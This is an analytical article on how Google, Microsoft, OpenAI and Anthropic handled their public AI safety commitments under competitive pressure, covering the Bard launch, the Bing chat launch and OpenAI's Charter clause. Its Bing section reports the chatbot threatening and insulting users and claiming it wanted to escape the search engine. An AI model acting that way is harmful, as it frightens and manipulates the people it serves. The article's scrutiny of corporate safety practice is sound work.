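# AI developers' safety commitments under competitive pressure, 2022–2025

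## What counts as a safety commitment and how it can be tested

AI safety commitments are public promises by technology companies to limit the harm that their AI systems might do. Many of the best-known ones date from 2022 to 2025, when a few frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) turned from research to mass-market products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google, Microsoft and Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI staff) released competing products within months. All four had published promises about safety, which competition then made harder to keep.

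When a company publishes a promise of caution, outsiders cannot tell whether it intends to keep the promise, because a company with no such intention could publish the same one. Its intention becomes clear only when caution requires the company to give something up.

The law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026) compared the corporate structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* and concluded that all three resolve any tension between mission and money in favour of money. If that holds without exception, their promises provide no information about how they will act. But some conduct is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, mainly to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned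 AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

### Commitments and pressure

A safety commitment is a public statement that a company will or will not do something to reduce harm from its AI systems. This definition excludes much of what companies publish. "Benefit humanity", which Lévesque found in some version at all three companies, specifies no action, so a company could hardly breach it. The definition also excludes forecasts. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is a prediction, although it reads like a promise to stop. If OpenAI never stopped, Altman's prediction would be wrong, but the company would not have broken a commitment.

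Competitive pressure is the loss of users, revenue, staff or technical lead to rivals that a company expects if it takes longer or spends more on safety. Companies act on their own forecasts of this loss, which outsiders have to infer from launch dates, memos and spending. Anthropic's stock-market filing of November 2026, which Lévesque cites, shows an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months. Companies with costs this large depend on investors, who can compare them with their rivals.

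Government pressure differs from competitive pressure, but the two can combine when a rival is willing to take the business that a company risks by refusing a government demand. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unfettered military use of its AI. The administration labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its models, and OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War, according to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*.

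### Four kinds of promise

Commitments differ in what the company gives up and in what an outsider would have to see in order to check them.

A resource promise sets aside money, people or computing power ("compute") for safety work. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its compute to one safety team. Checking such a promise requires knowing how much of the resource went to safety and how much the developer had in total, and developers seldom publish either figure.

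A process promise commits a company to a step before it acts, usually a review before launch. In an account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described its board's Safety and Security Committee as overseeing major releases and having the authority to delay them. A company can keep such a promise and still launch the same product on the same day as it would have without the review, if the review is short or the reviewers defer to management.

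Disclosure promises are commitments to publish information, usually in a system card or model card, a document about a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer releases with the model. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires OpenAI's for-profit arm to publish a report at least once a year on progress toward its mission. Anyone can check whether a report exists, but it is harder to judge whether it contains what readers need.

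An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a stated capability, the developer will have stated safeguards in place or stop work until it does. The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that triggers this duty. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause is the standard example. A company gives up almost nothing by making such a promise but may lose its technical lead by keeping it once a model crosses the threshold, so this is the kind of commitment where it is hardest to tell whether the company means what it says.

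### The Charter clause: a trigger that is hard to observe

In 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory, OpenAI published its Charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements and suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

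This is a drastic if-then commitment, and its condition is hard to test. Someone would have to judge that a rival has sound values, takes safety seriously, is ahead of OpenAI, and has a better than even chance of success within two years. None of these has an agreed measure, and the last depends partly on research that the rival keeps confidential. Two honest forecasters with the same information could put the odds at 30% and 60%. The Charter does not specify who decides, and the people best placed to decide would have to stop their own project. Companies can dispute test scores too, but a commitment tied to a score at least has a measured result.

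There was reportedly an obstacle on the "then" side too. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, Amodei, then at OpenAI, made the clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. The account rests on Amodei's own notes, and he now runs a competitor. If it is right, OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's consent to merge with the safer project, and Microsoft stood to lose by the merger.

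The clause remains in OpenAI's Charter, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to keep the company's incentives sound. OpenAI dropped the cap but kept the Charter in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI agreed that the new corporation would publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists use of the Charter's principles among the commitments the department secured. These commitments give the clause little protection, because the California memorandum requires 21 days' notice before OpenAI's nonprofit consents to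 certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control, but does not list edits to the Charter among them.

Altman's new principles, released in April 2026, contained no such clause. Desmarais took this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer rival. That may be a fair reading of the company's intentions, but Altman neither mentioned nor revoked the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. He promised openness about "when, how, and why our operating principles change" but did not explain why the clause was missing.

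Court testimony did not clear this up either. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. Asked about the Charter, Brockman answered "I think it is still accurate" (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), but he was speaking of the mission to serve humanity, not the separate duty to assist a rival. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that it still stands by the clause and to describe any preparations for acting on it. Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also proposed shared safety standards, but people with this view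 of competition would presumably need a lot of persuading before they joined forces with the front-runner.

### Six outcomes

Six codes cover what becomes of a promise under pressure.

- Kept: the company did what it had promised, by the time it had promised.
- Kept late: the company did it after the deadline, or after the launch that it was supposed to precede.
- Narrowed or reinterpreted: the company still professes the promise, but has changed the wording or the reading so that it demands less.
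- Openly withdrawn: the company announced that the promise no longer held, before acting against it.
- Broken: the company acted against the promise while it was in force.
- Cannot be checked: the public evidence does not settle whether the company kept it.

Timing and openness distinguish these categories. A company has withdrawn a rule if it publicly announces that it is dropping the rule before it launches, and has broken the rule if it launches first and edits the rule afterwards. A quiet edit that leaves a weaker rule in place counts as narrowing. Lateness has a separate code because a company that publishes a safety report three weeks after launch has still produced the report, but people used the model without it during those weeks.

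The Charter clause falls under "cannot be checked" because OpenAI has not announced its withdrawal and nobody has shown that a rival met the condition that would trigger it. A promise does little to restrain a company if nobody could detect a breach, and its continued presence on a website is weak evidence that the company would honor it.

The codes apply to the text of a promise, which a company can meet without serving the promise's purpose. California required OpenAI's nonprofit to add, within a year, one more director who does not also sit on the for-profit board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline, so the text of the commitment was "kept". The critics' page *OpenAI Report Card* gives the grade "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent", because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still serve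 on both boards. A defender could reply that one director with Christiano's background matters more than the head count. This disagreement is about the purpose of the requirement, so checking the appointment date against the deadline cannot settle it.

A company can also break the text of a commitment without harming its purpose, for example by missing a promised publication date while every safeguard is working. Treating compliance with the text and fulfillment of the purpose as a single question would let critics call any promise broken by defining its purpose broadly enough, and would let companies claim full credit for compliance that protected nobody.

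### What kinds of evidence there are, and how far to trust them

A company's own documents are the best source for what it promised and when, provided that someone has kept the old versions. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the wording year by year and found, without needing an insider, that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety. Such documents are much weaker evidence of what a company did, because the company is reporting on itself. OpenAI's account of its safety committee establishes that the committee has the power to delay a release, but not that it has ever done so. A signed agreement with a public authority is somewhat better evidence, because a false statement there can have legal consequences. However, the California Attorney General recorded that he was relying solely on what OpenAI had told him, so his signature does not independently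 verify the company's claims.

Sworn testimony did fill the gap about the committee. Not For Private Gain quotes its chair, Zico Kolter, as testifying in the Musk case that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had held up models on many other occasions. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, and the other side's lawyers can question them. But witnesses answer only what the lawyers ask, and it is still unknown when and why the committee stepped in. Sworn accounts can also conflict. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used testimony from several former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI within two hours, after the defence had argued that Musk sued too late. A suit can fail on that ground whether or not the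 company kept its promises, so the verdict may not show whether OpenAI did.

Private papers, whether leaked or released through a court, are useful because they weren't written to please the public. Musk's lawyers used a 2017 entry from Brockman's journal in which he asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. Wang reported that Brockman testified his entries expressed frustration and were not a plan. The lawyers' and Brockman's readings could both be true. An opponent or a journalist usually chooses which passages to quote from such papers, and readers seldom see the rest. Amodei's notes on the Microsoft veto have the same weakness.

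Anonymous staff are the least reliable source when nothing else supports their claims. Tech Brew reports that unnamed insiders believe the Charter no longer guides OpenAI's conduct. They may well be right, but readers cannot tell how many insiders there are, what decisions they witnessed, or whether they left on bad terms. Such claims are more credible when several insiders agree on a specific figure or date, and more credible still when a document confirms them.

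Outside audits should be the best evidence of conduct if the auditor has real access and is free to publish, but they are also the rarest kind. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the protocols for scope, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. The arrangement came too late to cover the episodes of 2022 to 2025.

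Evidence of a company's conduct can be ranked in a rough order of trust, starting with outside audits, followed by sworn testimony supported by documents from the time, private documents alone, the company's own account, and finally unnamed staff. The exception is a company's admission against its own interest, which deserves far more belief than its praise of itself.

### The episodes

| Episode | Developer | Kind of promise | Promise made | Main period of pressure |
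|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to ChatGPT | Google | Process | June 2018 | December 2022 to March 2023 |
| Launch of Bing chat | Microsoft | Process | June 2022 | February 2023 |
| Compute for superalignment | OpenAI | Resources | July 2023 | July 2023 to May 2024 |
| Time for safety testing before release | Several | Process | 2023 onward | 2023 to 2025 |
| Promises to governments | Several | Process, disclosure | July 2023 (White House); May 2024 (Seoul) | 2023 to 2025 |
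| Promise to pause | Anthropic | If-then | September 2023 | 2024 to 2026 |
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | If-then, process | December 2023 | 2024 to 2026 |
| Models delayed or withheld | Several | Varies; sometimes none | Varies | 2022 to 2026 |

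## Google's response to ChatGPT, 2022–2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT free to the public on 30 November 2022. Carpenter reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* (2022) that more than a million people had used it within six days. Google had already built a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had decided not to release it to the general public. Google made most of its money from search, and a program that answered questions directly looked like a substitute for search. Less than four months after ChatGPT's release, Google opened its own chatbot, Bard. ChatGPT's release started the commercial race among frontier developers, and Google had already published a detailed set of AI rules when it entered that race.

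### What Google had promised

In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced seven AI Principles. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Among other things, the company promised to avoid unfair bias and to build and test its AI for safety. Where it saw a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). Google would make that judgement itself, and no score or test result obliged it to stop.

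Google's central Responsible Innovation team reviewed projects against the principles. Reviewers multiplied the size of a possible harm by its likelihood and frequency, and considered the harm of not launching. They could approve a project, approve it with recommendations, or advise a more thorough rework. Google counted hundreds of reviews in 2022. LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021, had gone through eleven reviews by then.

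The reviews could affect what Google released. When Google tested its image generators internally in 2022, it first blocked all pictures of people. Staff complained that rival models allowed them, so researchers generated 20,000 synthetic faces, checked that a filter could catch the photorealistic ones, and relaxed the rule. Although rivals were already on the market, Google still withheld one of the generators, Imagen, from the public because early tests suggested that it favoured lighter skin and reproduced gender stereotypes.

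Google's review process was weak because most product teams did not have to request a review. Google said any employee was "encouraged to apply" for one. In a Bloomberg investigation reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), two employees described ethics reviews of products as almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were Google's cloud business, research papers and a few sensitive areas such as biometrics and children.

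Google also promised more resources in May 2021, when Marian Croak, its vice president in charge of responsible AI, said that her team would double to 200 researchers and that Pichai would raise the budget of a team that checked products for harm. Kanebridge News' *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*, a Wall Street Journal reprint, gives the timing only as "in the coming years". The pledge followed the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, which Google disputes.

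Before ChatGPT's release, Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022) reported that Google would not give headcounts or a timetable. Alex Hanna, who had left the team that February, said of the doubling, "That definitely hasn't happened." Croak replied that Google was still growing its responsible AI teams and investing more in them.

### Why Google kept LaMDA from the public

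The researchers behind Meena, an early version of LaMDA, wanted to release it in 2020, at least in a limited form. Google's leaders refused, saying it fell short of the company's AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager. Nemade was interviewed for a Wall Street Journal article that Fox Business reprinted as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder then at Google, later recalled that many colleagues were sceptical of LaMDA and raised safety concerns, ITPro reported. Suleyman had wanted to launch LaMDA, so he had little reason to present the objectors favourably.

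Google lost staff over the refusal. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had led the work, left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company, although Pichai personally asked them to stay. Losing researchers to a start-up is a form of competitive pressure, but Google did not reverse its decision in response.

But Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives feared for the company's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements and could make Google liable for a harmful reply, employees said in *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a Washington Post article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. In the same article, Gebru argued that Google had been slow because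 it had too little business incentive to risk its reputation. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that "reputational risk" required Google to act "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Entrepreneur.

Google's years of withholding LaMDA from the public are weak evidence of commitment to its principles, because a public chatbot threatened its business and a company that cared only about revenue would have done the same. After ChatGPT launched, waiting threatened the business too, so revenue became a reason to release a chatbot while Google's principles still favored restraint.

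About four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president of research, told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible for Google to let people produce material "en masse without any controls", at least at that stage. O'Brien (2023) published the remark three months later in *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, when Google was already working on its response to ChatGPT. Bard had controls when it opened, so Google did not strictly contradict him.

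### From code red to Bard

In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red", Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times. Pichai moved several teams onto new AI products, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He also brought in the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to discuss strategy, Tabahriti reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*.

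Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council and told them that Pichai was pushing hard for a release. He told them to fast-track AI projects, and some replied that they would maintain safety standards. Jen Gennai, the director of Responsible Innovation, described the meeting to her staff. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times report from April 2023, quotes a recording of her account. She said Walker had called AI "the company priority", asked the executives for their concerns and added "Let's get in line".

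In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation that said Google had created a fast review process, the "Green Lane", to push the staff who checked fairness and ethics to approve projects sooner. Development teams would find ways to review their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. OpenAI's Sam Altman said publicly that the word obviously meant "increase". He was probably right, since a company that wanted less risk would not need faster approvals. He also promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful.

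Google told the public none of this. On 11 January, during the code red, *Responsible AI* (Croak and Gennai, 2023) presented the company's most comprehensive report yet on how it put the AI Principles into practice.

Google announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft unveiled its Bing chatbot, and said testers would use it first. That month an employee posted a message in an internal group: "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Insurance Journal reported that nearly 7,000 people viewed the message and that many agreed Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong. Other staff who tried Bard before its release said it gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and scuba-diving tips likely to cause serious injury or death. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and called it an experiment.

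### The fairness bar

Before releasing a product, Google scored its readiness in several categories. Some, such as child safety, required a score of 100%. Another category was "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. At a meeting of her team in December 2022, Gennai suggested that Google could lower the required fairness score, saying that it might not have to reach 99% and that "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something".

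Bloomberg did not explain what the percentages measured. If they were simple pass rates, a drop from 99% to 80% would mean that failures rose from one in a hundred to one in five. Gennai was also speaking loosely about what might be enough, and Bard's actual score never became public. Her remark is good evidence that the head of the review team expected to relax a standard for the sake of speed, but much weaker evidence of how biased Bard was.

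Her proposal can be defended, since a company short of time could reasonably require a perfect score for child safety and accept a lower one for bias, particularly in a trial for a limited group of users. Employees gave a less flattering explanation, saying that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment.

### The disputed review

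In March, two members of Gennai's team submitted their risk evaluation of Bard. They thought Bard was not ready despite its safeguards and recommended blocking the launch. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation.

In response, Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed, and that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

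The two sides disagree about whether Gennai softened the stated risks or added to them, and only a comparison of the document's two versions could settle that. They disagree less about the recommendation, since Gennai argued that reviewers should not have made one, which fits the claim that she removed it. Her explanation is hard to reconcile with Google's description of the process a few months earlier, in which reviewers gave "launch guidance" that could extend to a full rework. LaMDA's earlier trial with outside users, in the AI Test Kitchen app, was also experimental, and Google had cited its multiple reviews as a sign of care.

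A former employee later told Fox News Digital that Gennai's explanation was false (Fox Business, *Former Google employee*). Google replied that the claims were old, reflected one person's view and misrepresented how it launched products. This single unnamed source adds little, because Gennai's on-the-record replies already establish the more important point that senior leaders approved the launch through a process in which reviewers had no say on whether to proceed.

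Some staff thought the launch was justified because they believed that Google had run sufficient safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others wanted to release new technology to the public early because users' feedback would improve it faster. Google told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates, so the objectors may have reduced the number of people exposed at first. But the AI Principles concerned a product's own benefits and risks. Being safer than ChatGPT is a different standard, and a company that compares itself with its least careful rival will lower its standards whenever that rival does.

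### How much ChatGPT changed

Much of the weakness predated ChatGPT. Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs by February 2021, and more than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that their departures were a turning point. In January 2022 Google refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time researcher, publish a paper on the security and privacy risks of the largest models. Product teams could already skip an ethics review in most cases. Gebru thought the people who warned of harms had never had any power. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she said.

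Google had also been moving toward a release. In August 2022 it gave some consumers a limited version of LaMDA. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google fired after he claimed LaMDA was sentient, said the company had planned a full release for the end of that year. In 2025 Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said it had waited because the product still had many issues and had not reached a level at which "people would've been okay with Google putting out that product". Goldman (2025) reported both remarks in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*. Pichai was speaking in hindsight and had an interest in making the gap with OpenAI look small. Still, his explanation concerns quality and public tolerance, which fits the commercial account of Google's caution at least as well as the ethical one.

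ChatGPT's own effect was narrower. Google's management could already override the review process, and competition gave it a reason to do so. The dates make this fairly clear. The code red, Walker's instruction, the Green Lane and Gennai's remark about fairness all came within about two months of ChatGPT's release, and the people involved gave the need for speed as their reason. Google's leaders had cited the AI Principles when they refused to release a chatbot before November 2022, but by March 2023 they had approved one against the advice of the reviewers who applied those principles.

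Meta, Facebook's parent company, felt similar pressure. It had released a chatbot called BlenderBot three months before ChatGPT, but it drew little interest. "The reason it was boring was because it was made safe," said Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. After ChatGPT's success, Meta employees circulated memos urging the company to approve AI projects faster, according to one of them in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, replied that the company always tried to keep reviews efficient but prioritized making the right decisions. The memos are evidence that some staff wanted faster approval, but there is no comparable account of managers changing a rule in response.

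### OpenAI's code red, December 2025

Three years later, OpenAI was the one responding to Google. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to strong test results, and on 1 December Altman declared a "code red" of his own in a memo to staff. ChatGPT still had 800 million weekly users, but OpenAI was losing money and counting on raising another $100 billion. Goldman, citing The Information, reported that Altman said the company would put more resources into improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including its plans for advertising. Altman also promised that a new reasoning model would come out the following week.

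Safety work was not among the projects that OpenAI reportedly put aside. If that account is complete, OpenAI responded to its emergency by delaying revenue, whereas Google had sped up its reviews and lowered its standards. But only part of the memo is public, and the account of Google's conduct took up to five months to emerge and relied on more than a dozen insiders. It is also unclear how much time testers had with OpenAI's new model, which was due within a week.

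Such alarms have become routine in the industry. In April 2026, after Anthropic previewed a stronger model, Brin urged Google DeepMind at a staff meeting to move faster, according to a person familiar with his remarks cited in Cai (2026), *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*.

### Outcome

Google **narrowed or reinterpreted** its promise to govern its products by the AI Principles. It did not fully keep the promise, because it lowered the fairness bar and ruled that reviewers of an experiment could not advise against launching it. Google did not announce either change. Calling the promise broken would be too strong, because the principles left the weighing of risks and benefits to Google and never gave reviewers a veto. In 2026, Google was still publishing reports on how it applied the principles to its products.

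Google's pledge to double its ethics team to 200 researchers cannot be checked. The company set no firm deadline and declined to give numbers in 2022. The target implies that the team began with about 100 researchers, but there is no later headcount. The team lost at least three people, including its head of governance, in the layoffs of January 2023, but this does not show whether it had grown or shrunk since 2021.

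## Microsoft's launch of Bing chat, February 2023

Microsoft had less to lose than Google in releasing a chatbot, because its search engine, Bing, had only a small share of the market. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, which gave it early access to OpenAI's models. On 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard, Microsoft unveiled a new Bing with a built-in chatbot and opened it to a limited number of users. Some of them soon reported that the chatbot had insulted or threatened them.

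### What Microsoft had promised

In June 2022 Microsoft published its Responsible AI Standard, a set of rules for applying its AI principles to its products. The Standard required product teams to assess a system's impact and tell people about its capabilities and limitations, as Microsoft (2023) later explained in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. A team could do both and still release a badly behaved chatbot, because neither requirement set a minimum for how well a system had to behave.

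Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, restated the company's rules in early February 2023, days before the launch. He wrote that technologies like AI need "new rules of the road". The Decoder noted that his conditions for a good outcome included a well-prepared society and clear guidelines, and that neither existed when Bing chat opened. Those conditions were too vague to count as a commitment. Smith was more specific about the chatbot in a blog post quoted by Semafor, where he said that Microsoft's researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the technology's potential harms, built ways to measure them and worked on reducing them.

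The Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft ran jointly with OpenAI, came closest to a real checkpoint. Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model above them needed a review before its first release or its use in a new product. Staff from both companies wrote up how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, and the board examined their write-up. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately. Outsiders could not tell which models needed the board's review. In August 2024, two members of the US Congress were still asking OpenAI by letter what the threshold was (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

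### From Sydney to the new Bing

Microsoft began testing a chatbot in India in late 2020 under the code name Sydney. On 23 November 2022 a user there, Deepa Gupta, posted a conversation on Microsoft's support forum in which Sydney became rude after being compared with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that no one would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that the post was still online three months later, but could not confirm that the replies were genuine. Semafor found another user on the forum who wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know which product the complaints concerned.

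Microsoft received Gupta's warning a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began, but it apparently never reached the people in charge. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had operated in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

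Microsoft launched Bing chat even though OpenAI had also urged caution, according to a Wall Street Journal report of June 2023. OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building a search chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to Business Standard's summary of the report, *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023). The warning also covered the time it might take to reduce inaccurate and strange responses (Lokmat Times, 2023).

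The same report described rivalry between the partners. OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before opening ChatGPT to the public, as Microsoft was starting to build OpenAI's models into Bing. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would upstage their product, while others thought lessons from how people used ChatGPT could improve Bing. OpenAI therefore had a competing product when it advised Microsoft to slow down, and its motives may have been mixed, but its prediction was accurate.

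At the launch, Microsoft would not say which model the new Bing used. According to Neuron Makers, an online history of the industry, Microsoft confirmed in March that it was GPT-4, which it had put into Bing weeks before OpenAI announced the model. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was open about the commercial aim, saying he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

Within a week of the launch, there were reports that the chatbot had made death threats or had called users threats, according to an AI Incident Database entry dated 14 February. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Microsoft responded within days by limiting each conversation to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged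 Bing Chat AI in India*. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft needed months of further work before it allowed long conversations again, according to Tom Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*.

### Why the chatbot misbehaved

A language model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A hostile reply becomes part of the input for the next one, which makes more hostility likely. As the conversation grows, the developer's standing instructions also make up a smaller share of the input. This would explain why long conversations could go so badly and why a limit on turns helped.

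Microsoft confirmed part of this explanation. Jordi Ribas, its vice president for search and AI, wrote on 21 February that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model" and lead to a tone Microsoft had not intended. In a later paper, the company gave "conversational drift" as the reason for the limit. Neither statement specifies a mechanism, so the details about hostile text and fading instructions are inferences from how such models generally work.

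The claim that Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 with too little tuning is also an inference. Microsoft confirmed that the model was GPT-4, and the Journal reported that it was an early version. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it under its own name, and Bing may have missed some of that work. Because the chatbot often repeated itself, some outside observers guessed that it had received no reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. But a published account that drew on sources at Microsoft described such training, and settling the question would require the companies' training records.

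If Microsoft's paper is accurate, a lack of testing does not seem to be the explanation. The paper describes extensive attempts by Microsoft and OpenAI to make the model misbehave, followed by many rounds of similar tests on the Bing application before the preview. Other testers looked for problems that might come up in ordinary use. They may never have held conversations as long as Roose's, or they may have seen odd behaviour and thought it tolerable.

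### The India test and the missing approval

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, made a more serious allegation in a New York Times story that NZ Herald republished. He said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4. By his account, the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

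Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied it. He said the India tests had used no OpenAI models and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate.

At that point the allegation looked weak. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the whistleblowers' charges thin, although it noted that confidentiality agreements might be keeping them from saying more. Microsoft then reversed its position and admitted that an early version of GPT-4 had run in India before the safety board approved it. Warren and Trahan cited the admission in a letter dated 8 August 2024, so it came before the New Yorker investigation of April 2026, not after it as Madhyamam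 reports.

Microsoft's admission is strong evidence because it goes against the company's interest, and it also casts doubt on the company's other statements. In February 2023 Microsoft described Sydney as a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it began testing in 2020. That was true of 2020 but left out GPT-4. Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" board is also puzzling, because Microsoft's 2023 paper dated the joint board's procedures to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed.

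It is less clear what OpenAI's directors knew. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in their New Yorker investigation that an employee stopped Tasha McCauley, then a director, as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, according to the passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that the breach was "kind of completely ignored". The Wall Street Journal had also reported earlier that Microsoft ran the test without the joint board's approval, according to a summary by Windows Central.

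These accounts do not establish whether Altman concealed the test or did not know about it when he briefed the directors. According to Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership it was under way. Someone at OpenAI must have known enough to object, but it may not have been Altman.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had cleared three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had cleared only one. The source for this account is a book by the Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders.

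Sworn testimony in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit described a similar incident. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Tokenfeed, a much weaker source, adds that she checked with OpenAI's general counsel and made sure the model went through the board.

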